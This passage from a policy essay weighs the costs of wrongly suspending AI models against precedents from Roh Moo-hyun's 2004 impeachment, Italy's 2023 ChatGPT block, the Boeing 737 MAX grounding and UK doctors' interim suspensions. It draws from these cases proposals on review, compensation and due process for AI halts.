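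The choice of dates can therefore make the suspension look very expensive or almost free. The KOSPI ended February at 883.42, according to KDI's *Economic Bulletin* (2004), and was 13 percent lower on the day of the reinstatement. A critic could quote that fall, and a defender could quote the 10.3 percent rise before the election. The won weakened by less than 1 percent between the end of February and the reinstatement.

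Longer comparisons are no more informative, because the KOSPI rose by almost the same percentage after opposite rulings. Asia Business Daily's *KOSPI Rebounded After Previous Impeachment Rulings* reports that the index rose 16 percent in the year after the Court reinstated Roh and 17.6 percent in the year after it removed Park.

An event study could give a better estimate. It compares the change in share prices around an event with the change predicted from the rest of the market. *The cost of presidential impeachment to politically connected firms* (2019) used prices from every trade to examine Park's case, and found that companies that had donated to foundations allegedly controlled by her confidante lost value when she was removed. No similar study of Roh's suspension is known. One would be feasible, because the Assembly voted while the stock exchange was open, many hours after the Madrid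 bombings.

None of the three main credit rating agencies downgraded South Korea during Roh's suspension. According to a later credit report quoted by KED Global, Park's impeachment did no major damage to the country's credit profile either. On this evidence, Roh's suspension had at most a small, temporary financial cost.

### Decisions under the acting president

Fortune (2025), on Yoon's suspension, argues that a long political crisis can keep a government from acting until it is too late, and that markets miss this larger harm. There are few clear examples of this from 2004. Goh Kun, the acting president, vetoed two bills within two weeks of taking over, so he did not limit himself to routine business.

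The deployment of South Korean troops to Iraq was delayed, but the suspension was not the main reason. The Assembly had approved the deployment in February, and the army had planned to go to Kirkuk in the spring. In March the government gave up on Kirkuk because of the danger there and a disagreement with the United States about the mission. The main force left only in August and went to a different region. An elected president might have settled the new location sooner.

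Roh's own program also had to wait. According to the Hyundai Research Institute, The New York Times expected after the ruling that he would soften the National Security Law, which treats North Korea as an enemy, and strengthen competition law. But before the suspension he had too few allies in the Assembly to pass either measure, and he got a majority largely because of the impeachment. He therefore probably gained more from the majority than he lost from the two-month delay.

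### Who paid in 2004

Roh lost 63 days, or about 3 percent, of his five-year term, which still ended as scheduled in February 2008. He kept his salary while suspended. By the time he returned, his allies controlled the Assembly, and Reuters' headline described him as "stronger after court ruling".

The accusing parties lost the most, falling from a combined 212 seats to 130 in the election five weeks later. This was a severe penalty for a mistaken accusation, but it depended on the timing of the election. It was also temporary, because the Grand National Party won the presidency in 2007 and a majority in the Assembly in 2008. An official who wrongly suspends an AI system would rarely face voters so soon, or at all.

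The public's loss is the hardest to measure. Voters were without the president they had chosen, and the argument over his impeachment drew attention away from other issues in an election that chose the legislature for the next four years. About 12,000 of Roh's supporters protested near the Assembly on the first evening alone. Some investors lost money by selling in the panic, but whoever bought their shares gained when prices recovered, so the country as a whole lost much less than the fall in share values.

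### Italy's halt of ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because a fault had let some users see other people's conversations and personal information. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. It said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models. OpenAI blocked Italian internet addresses on March 31 and lifted the block on April 28, after adding age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

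In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, had not been open enough with users, and had failed to notify the Garante of the March 2023 breach. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI said the fine was disproportionate because it was nearly 20 times the company's Italian revenue in the period, and that it would appeal.

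The fine does not show that the halt was justified, because the Garante was judging its own accusation. An appeal court can review the violations independently, but it could uphold all of them without deciding whether they were urgent enough to justify taking the service away from everyone in Italy. The halt is useful here mainly because it was sudden and limited to Italy, so economists could compare Italians with other Europeans who kept their access.

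### Programmers' output

The most quoted result, that Italian programmers' output fell by half, comes from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023). The paper studied about 8,200 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. About 1,800 were in Italy and the rest in Austria and France. The paper compared the change in the Italians' activity after the block with the change in the others' activity over the same days.

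The 50 percent figure refers only to releases, which are finished versions of software that others can install. On a typical day, about 2.4 percent of users affiliated with a company or other organization published one. In the first two working days of the block, the Italians' chance of publishing a release fell by 1.2 percentage points relative to the others. Broader measures of their output did not change significantly, and neither did releases over the next three working days. Users without an affiliation showed no significant effect.

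The economists replaced this paper a year later with a larger one that reached a different conclusion. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) covers more than 36,000 users over the four working days before the block and the four after it, and adds Spain to the comparison countries. The main outcome is whether a user did any productive work on GitHub on a given day, such as submitting or reviewing code.

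Overall, the block had no significant effect on output. Users who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, whom the economists treated as less experienced, became about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and projects accepted more of the changes they proposed. Experienced users' output did not change significantly. One sign of a loss was that Italian users as a group became almost a third less likely to close an issue, which usually means resolving a reported bug or request, although only 1.4 percent of users closed an issue on a typical day.

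The economists suggest that beginners became more productive without ChatGPT because it had been giving them faulty code that took a long time to correct. They cite a study in which 52 percent of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong and people overlooked the errors 39 percent of the time. They also say ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction. Their data cover what programmers produced but not how they used the chatbot.

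Many Italians also got around the block. On the first working day, an index of Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, was 52 points out of 100 above the level the economists predicted from other EU countries. The number of people using hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals users' locations, rose by roughly a tenth over the week. Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology. The studies therefore measured the loss of one website for people who had alternatives, and probably understate the effect of a complete shutdown.

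### Share prices and financial analysts

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found a much larger cost for some companies. They matched 228 listed Italian companies with 228 from other European countries in the same industries and of similar size and profitability. During the block, Italian information and professional services companies, whose work ChatGPT could best do or assist, lost 8.7 percent of their market value relative to what the matched companies' share prices predicted. Smaller and younger companies also did worse than larger and older ones.

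The Italian stock market as a whole did not react significantly, possibly because losses at some companies offset gains at competitors that the block protected. The estimate also gives more weight to larger companies, so bad news at a few big ones during those four weeks could have strongly affected it. Bertomeu and colleagues tested whether the exposed companies were more sensitive to bad news about Italy by looking at August 2022, when the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italian government debt. The exposed companies did not underperform then, which makes that explanation less likely.

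Share prices at the exposed companies did not rebound in the two months after ChatGPT returned. If investors had worried only about losing the chatbot for a few weeks, prices should have recovered once the block ended. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the block may have damaged confidence in these companies' long-term prospects by making future regulation harder to predict. In that case, most of the 8.7 percent reflects fear of what regulators might do next, and a regulator could reduce this cost by explaining when it would use its power again.

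The same paper also compared financial analysts in Italy with analysts in other countries who covered the same Italian companies. The analysts in Italy became 10.9 percentage points less likely to issue a forecast in a given month. This comparison is a strong design because any change in a company's prospects should affect both groups. The published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), concentrates on the analysts and adds that forecasts became less accurate. Its abstract does not include the share price result.

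Savat (2023) reports in *A cautionary tale* that Bertomeu criticized the Garante for acting without consulting the people affected and said that regulators should always weigh costs against benefits. The studies measure only the costs, since none of them estimates what the privacy protections were worth to users. Consulting everyone first would defeat the purpose of an urgent halt. But the Garante could have estimated the costs during the four weeks and published its reasoning before deciding how long to continue.

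All these results describe models and habits from 2023. ChatGPT was four months old, few companies had built it into their products, and it often got programming questions wrong. A halt today could interrupt agents that do a full day's work on their own, and the finding that beginners do better without AI may no longer hold. But customers also have more good models to switch to, which reduces their losses. The Italian figures are best used as evidence that losses vary greatly between groups, not as an estimate of *c*, the daily cost of halting a safe system.

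### Losses from the Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide in June 2026, so customers could not regain access with a VPN. But a customer who moved to Opus 4.8 kept most of the benefit of using AI, losing only the difference in quality between the suspended model and Opus 4.8 for 19 days, plus the work of switching.

The timing also limited the damage. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so most businesses had not had time to build much on it, although Legion LegalTech said in its lawsuit that it had. The same order a year later would have interrupted far more products. Regulators therefore have a reason to examine a new model closely in its first days, when a mistaken halt does the least harm.

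The harm to the security teams that lost Mythos 5 depends on whether attackers exploited a flaw that the model would have found and someone would have repaired in time. No such attack is publicly known, but one would be hard to recognize because nobody can be sure what the model would have found if it had stayed on.

Anthropic's lost sales would be a poor measure of the total cost. If a customer switched from Fable 5 to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, OpenAI gained the sale that Anthropic lost. The economy as a whole lost only the effort of switching and any difference in how useful the two models were. A regulator that counted Anthropic's full loss without subtracting OpenAI's gain would overestimate the cost of suspending a model. It would underestimate the cost if it ignored customers who kept paying for a subscription while using a weaker model, because their loss would not appear in Anthropic's accounts.

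Investors also had to consider the risk, which Bove noted, that the government might switch off Anthropic's models whenever it saw fit. An analyst in Constellation Research's *Anthropic shuts down Fable 5, Mythos 5* found it hard to imagine either Anthropic or OpenAI going public with so much uncertainty about whether they could launch new models. Anthropic published its filing in October anyway, so the order did not stop the sale, but it may still affect what investors are willing to pay. In May they had valued the company at $965 billion. If the risk of another order reduced that by even 1 percent, the owners would lose almost $10 billion, which could well be more than the 19 days of interrupted service cost them. But Anthropic's settlement with the government may have reassured some investors.

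### Costs that continue after reinstatement

An authority that has wrongly suspended someone may hesitate to act on a later accusation that is right. After Roh's reinstatement, the National Assembly did not impeach anyone for more than twelve years. In the autumn of 2016, opposition leaders were slow to move against Park partly because they feared another backlash from voters. Their caution probably improved the result, since they waited until members of Park's own party were ready to vote with them. The caution did not last, and the Assembly passed many impeachments from 2023 onward.

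AI regulators have shown less hesitation. The Garante blocked DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, less than two years after it halted ChatGPT. The US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was still offline. Authorities in France, Spain and Germany were more cautious in April 2023, when they opened investigations into ChatGPT but left it running. They may have learned from the criticism of Italy, or thought the Italian order was already putting enough pressure on OpenAI.

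A mistaken suspension can also make a later, justified one less effective, at least if the block covers only one country, because users learn how to get around it. People who installed a VPN to reach ChatGPT could use it the next time a government blocked a service, even a dangerous one. The political scientists William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts found a similar effect in China in 2014, when a sudden block on Instagram led users to adopt VPNs, which also gave them access to other sites the government had blocked for years.

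Customers may protect themselves in more expensive ways. Constellation Research predicted that governments would speed up work on their own AI models after June, because no country could accept having a model withdrawn without warning. A second supplier makes sense for a hospital or a power company whatever regulators do, since hosted models also fail for technical reasons. Building a national model costs much more, and if a government built one only because of the American orders, the expense would far exceed any losses that 19 days without Fable 5 could have caused.

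### Who could compensate whom

An official suspended by mistake in South Korea gets the job back but has little chance of damages. The State Compensation Act allows damages only if the official who caused the harm broke the law intentionally or negligently, and the Court held that the vote against Roh was lawful. The Constitution also protects Assembly members from liability for how they vote.

American companies would face similar obstacles. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for some kinds of harm its employees cause, but it excludes decisions that involve policy judgment, and that exclusion would probably cover an order like Lutnick's. The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes. But in 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, so an AI developer would struggle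 to win compensation for a halt of a few weeks.

European law allows claims against EU institutions for sufficiently serious breaches, but the payments can be tiny. The Commission wrongly blocked a merger between the French companies Schneider Electric and Legrand in 2001. Schneider asked for about €1.7 billion and received €50,000 after years of litigation.

Federal courts in the United States have a better rule for disputes between private parties. A company that asks for a preliminary injunction must normally deposit security, which pays for the other side's losses if the injunction turns out to be wrongful. The federal government is exempt. Congress could remove that exemption for AI holds, but a regulator that had to pay from its own budget would suspend too rarely, because it would bear the cost of its mistakes and gain nothing from preventing harm. Paying from general taxation, or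 from a fund that all large developers contribute to, would avoid that problem.

Compensation can also encourage people to report problems. The US Department of Agriculture pays poultry farmers for birds they have to destroy because of bird flu, partly so that they will report outbreaks early. A developer that promptly reported a fault in its own system could likewise recover part of its losses if the regulator then overreacted. The payment would have to depend on the developer having taken reasonable precautions, or developers would have less reason to find faults before release.

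Customers have the strongest claim, since they neither caused the fault nor ordered the halt. Their losses are also the hardest to prove individually, because there may be millions of customers and most will have lost very little. The simplest remedy is for developers to refund fees automatically for the days a model is unavailable, then recover the money from the fund if a tribunal finds the suspension was mistaken. A settlement like Anthropic's produces no such finding, so a compensation law would have to let customers ask for a ruling even after the developer and the regulator had settled.

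Accusations that are true but minor need a separate rule. Roh had broken the law, and a developer in his position would be partly responsible for its own suspension. The tribunal could therefore reduce the developer's share of the compensation while paying the developer's customers in full.

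## Where the comparison between a president and an AI system holds and where it fails

Roh kept his salary and got his office back, whereas an AI developer whose system is suspended starts losing income within hours and may never regain some of its customers. Some differences like this weaken the case for an AI regulator relying on the Korean precedent, while others strengthen it.

### Substitutes and repairs

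Goh Kun had all the legal powers of the president he replaced, so ministries and foreign governments could deal with the office as before. A fallback model is a different product, which may be worse at the task or require customers to change their software. If customers have no adequate substitute, a halt does more damage than one would expect from the Korean case. If several good models compete, it may do less, because customers can choose their own replacement, while Koreans had to accept the prime minister.

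Regulators could make halts less disruptive by requiring developers to keep the previous model available for some months after each release. Anthropic already does something similar on a small scale when it passes Fable 5's blocked requests to Opus 4.8.

A developer can change an AI system during the review, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's safeguards. Roh had no equivalent option during his trial, because the charges concerned what he had already said, and a promise to stay neutral in future would not have affected them. Being able to repair the system favors suspension, because the halt can end once the system is fixed. But it also makes mistaken suspensions harder to identify, since a ruling that the repaired version is safe doesn't establish whether the regulator was right to halt the original. The developer should therefore have to preserve an exact copy of the suspended model and its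 safeguards so that the tribunal can test both versions. CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards on Fable 5, which suggests that this is practical.

### How far one order reaches

The National Assembly can suspend only South Korea's own president, but an order against a hosted model can reach far beyond the country that issues it. Lutnick's decision in June affected users around the world who had no vote in American elections and little chance of challenging it in court. An order against a downloadable model does not reach far enough, because copies keep running wherever people ignore it.

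Both differences are reasons not to copy the Korean rule. For hosted models, a regulator could limit an order to its own territory, as Italy did with ChatGPT, and let other governments decide for themselves. That would help protect local users from dangers such as a privacy breach or bad medical advice, but it would do little against attackers, who can connect from another country.

### Rights and elections

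Because Roh's suspension affected no private rights, the Constitutional Court did not require the National Assembly to hear him first. Suspending an AI system does affect the private rights of its developer and paying customers. This is a reason to give the accused more protection than Roh had, though not necessarily a hearing before the halt.

The US Supreme Court has ruled on similar suspensions. In 1979 it held that New York could suspend a harness-racing trainer without a prior hearing after his horse tested positive for a drug, but owed him a prompt hearing afterwards. In 1988 it accepted a wait of up to 90 days for a suspended bank president, partly because a grand jury had already found grounds to charge him. An AI developer facing only a regulator's accusation would have a better argument for a faster hearing.

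National security does not remove these rights entirely. President Obama ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell its wind farm projects near a naval site in Oregon, but in 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that the government should have shown the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond. A developer might find it harder to win against an export order, because American courts have traditionally recognized no constitutional right to trade with foreigners.

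The grave violation test protects the voters' choice of president, but nobody elected Fable 5. Hundreds of millions of people may choose to use a model, but their choice gives it no authority over people who don't use it and might be harmed by an attack. A tribunal could therefore permanently withdraw a model for a less serious fault than removing a president requires. Withdrawal is also less final than removal from office, since the developer can release a corrected successor.

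An AI system has a weaker mandate than an elected president, so the final decision on it needs a lower bar than the Korean one. But the accuser's mandate is weaker too, since a regulator can act without a parliamentary vote, and the order that starts the suspension therefore needs a stronger check than in Korea.

### Evidence that testers can reproduce

The Court had a record of Roh's remarks, but it could not repeat the press conference to see whether he would make them again. Engineers can give a model the same request a thousand times. They can also give that request to competing models, as Anthropic did after the June order, to judge how serious the fault is.

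Even a few days of testing can change the estimate of danger, which favors short halts. But a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so failing to reproduce a fault doesn't show that it is gone. Tests also can't settle how attackers would use the model, which may be the main point in dispute.

### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

An airliner has more in common with an AI system than a president does. A manufacturer builds many copies of one design, so a single software fault can endanger all of them. Engineers can also reproduce the fault and repair it.

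On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing had added a program called MCAS to make the aircraft easier to handle, but MCAS relied on a single sensor. EASA (2020), the European Union's aviation safety agency, explains that when that sensor failed, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

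In December 2018, FAA staff estimated that the 737 MAX fleet would suffer more than 15 fatal crashes over about 30 years without a repair. The FAA expected a repair by July 2019 and did not ground the aircraft. The estimate appears in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff that is very critical of both Boeing and the FAA.

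That decision looks terrible in hindsight, but the forecast covered an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft, and fewer than 400 were in service. If the risk was proportional to the number of aircraft, the forecast implied about a 2 percent chance of another crash before July. A regulator could have considered that too low to justify grounding the fleet.

The rough calculation's weak point was the assumption that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly if MCAS misfired. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond, long enough to lose a real aircraft. Boeing could find no record of having told the FAA. If one pilot in ten had failed instead of one in a hundred, the same calculation would have given about a 20 percent chance of a crash before July. An AI regulator using the break-even formula could make the same error if a developer withheld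 its worst test results.

The repair also took much longer than Boeing expected. In November 2018 a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that the repair might be ready in about six weeks, but the aircraft did not return to service until two years later. A regulator that leaves a system running because the developer has promised a repair should set a date for halting the system if the repair isn't ready.

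On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. By March 12, China, Australia, Britain, Singapore, EASA and others had grounded the aircraft. That evening the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, announced that the agency's data provided "no basis to order grounding", according to the FAA's timeline (2021).

The FAA reversed itself the next day. New satellite data showed that the two flights had followed similar paths, and a part from the wreckage showed that the wing flaps had been retracted, the position in which MCAS could operate. President Trump also called for a grounding that day, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019). Political pressure may have influenced the timing, but the FAA did have better evidence than on the previous evening.

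The grounding order, printed in the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), took effect at once but let aircraft already in the air complete their flights. It also allowed flights without passengers for testing and storage. An AI order could likewise let testers keep using the model. The grounding would last until the FAA decided that the emergency was over. Anyone with a substantial interest had 60 days to challenge the order in court.

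The FAA lifted the order on November 18, 2020, after 20 months. The agency had certified the aircraft, allowed it to keep flying after the first crash, ordered the grounding and decided when to end it, so it had reasons to avoid finding faults in its own earlier work. CAISI would be in a similar position if it reviewed a model it had tested before release.

Other countries' regulators provided some of the missing independence. EASA did not accept the FAA's clearance as sufficient and examined the whole flight control system. According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), damage to a bundle of wires could move the aircraft's stabilizer without a command from the pilots, a risk that the original certification should have eliminated. EASA cleared the repaired aircraft in January 2021. Foreign testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute could provide a similar check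 on an AI model if the developer and its government gave them access.

The grounding also uncovered problems unrelated to the crashes. Boeing found rags, tools and other debris inside about half of the roughly 400 undelivered aircraft it inspected, many of them in the fuel tanks. Such findings support a broad review, but a regulator could abuse that breadth. If officials may search a suspended system until they find some fault, they can justify almost any halt afterwards. The Korean rule that the Court may try only the charges in the resolution prevents this. An AI regulator that finds a new fault during a halt should have to issue a new order with its own reasons.

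By January 2020, Boeing expected the grounding to cost more than $18 billion in total, including compensation for airlines (Fortune, 2020). Yet few would call the grounding a mistake after two crashes and 346 deaths. The FAA erred by letting the aircraft keep flying after the first crash. The case therefore supports early action more strongly than Roh's does, but it only weakly supports halting a model that has not yet harmed anyone.

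It also does not show that a halt must continue until the cause is clear. In 2013 the FAA grounded another Boeing aircraft, the 787, after its batteries overheated. Airlines resumed flights about three months later, with the batteries in stronger enclosures, although investigators still did not know exactly what had gone wrong. Limiting an AI agent's permissions can contain an unexplained fault in the same way.

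### British doctors suspended before a hearing

The General Medical Council (GMC), which registers doctors in the UK, investigates complaints against them. It refers urgent cases to an interim orders tribunal at the Medical Practitioners Tribunal Service, which decides whether to restrict the doctor in the meantime. The tribunal can suspend the doctor, impose conditions such as supervision, or do nothing. The Professional Standards Authority's *General Medical Council Performance Review* describes the service as the GMC's own hearings service, so the tribunal is not fully separate from the accuser, but different people bring the case and decide it.

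The tribunal may act if an order is necessary to protect the public, otherwise desirable in the public interest, or in the doctor's own interests. It makes no findings of fact, according to the 2018 guidance quoted in The National Archives' *Sheela Jogula Ramaswamy v General Medical Council*, a High Court judgment. Instead, its members assess how dangerous the doctor might be if the complaint is right. Roh was suspended without a provisional test of this kind.

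The results are very different from Korea's automatic suspensions. The figures in the GMC's *Fitness to Practise annual statistics report* (2024) add up to 1,529 tribunal outcomes from 2019 to 2023.

| Outcome | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | 190 | 12% |
| Conditions | 1,033 | 68% |
| No order | 306 | 20% |

If every referral had led to an automatic suspension, about seven in eight of these decisions would have been harsher than the tribunal thought necessary. Conditions may be easier to design for doctors, because colleagues can supervise their work, than for a model that answers millions of questions a day. But the figures suggest that a quick review of how serious a case is can change most outcomes, even before anyone has established the facts.

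An interim order can last at most 18 months unless the High Court extends it. The tribunal must review it every six months, or sooner if there is reason to think it is no longer appropriate, according to the GMC's *Interim orders tribunals*. Hearings are private, and the public can see that a doctor is under a restriction but not the details of the allegations. A regulator could similarly announce that it had restricted a model without publishing the jailbreak that prompted the restriction.

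A doctor can also ask the High Court to end an order. According to a judgment published by The National Archives, the court makes its own decision but gives weight to the expert tribunal, so the doctor has to show that the tribunal was wrong. But if the GMC wants an extension, it must persuade the court that the restriction should continue, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley. An AI law could do the same over a much shorter period. Reasonable suspicion could be enough to justify the first few days of a halt, but the regulator would then have to justify each extension with evidence.

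The High Court has overturned some suspensions. In 2022 it ruled for a general practitioner because conditions would have been enough and the tribunal had not properly explained its decision (Docherty, 2022). In an earlier case, according to Kingsley Napley, the tribunal had failed to consider the effect on the doctor's patients. The firm also describes a ruling that a panel had acted "wrongly and unlawfully" by relying partly on complaints missing from the notice of the hearing. A court reviewing a hold on an AI system could apply all these grounds, asking whether a filter would have been enough, what users would lose, and whether the developer knew what it was accused of.

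No known published figure shows how many doctors the GMC suspended and later cleared. According to the GMC, its case examiners considered 679 investigated cases in 2025 and closed 309 (46 percent) without further action. That percentage doesn't measure how often suspensions were reversed, because most of those doctors had probably never been suspended, and many cases closed because the doctor had already dealt with the problem. The British system is therefore useful as an example of how to run a provisional review, but not for estimating how often its suspensions are mistaken.

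Failures to suspend are easier to look for among doctors and nurses than in the case of Korea's president. The Independent used freedom of information requests to count doctors and nurses who faced allegations but were under no interim suspension or restriction. The figures don't show how long they worked or whether they harmed anyone. Still, if a regulator kept a list of AI incidents where it decided against a halt, others could check those decisions later.

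### Which lessons from 2004 carry over

The Court's concern with the gravity of the charges is the part of the case that best applies to AI systems. The Court considered gravity only at the end of Roh's case, but British tribunals consider it at the start, and an AI regulator could too. The requirement to state the charges in writing and keep to them also applies, as does the separation of accuser and judge. The 737 MAX shows the risk of letting the agency that approved a product act as both.

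The automatic suspension and the choice between full reinstatement and removal do not carry over to an AI system, and the threshold for removing a president is too high for a product. A single ruling at the end suits a case about a president's past speech, which cannot change, but a model under repair needs a new decision whenever the evidence or the model changes.

These precedents help little with downloadable models, because anyone can copy such a model, whereas a suspended doctor is one person and an airliner can't be copied quickly. For these models, the more useful part of aviation law is the requirement to certify an aircraft before it carries passengers.
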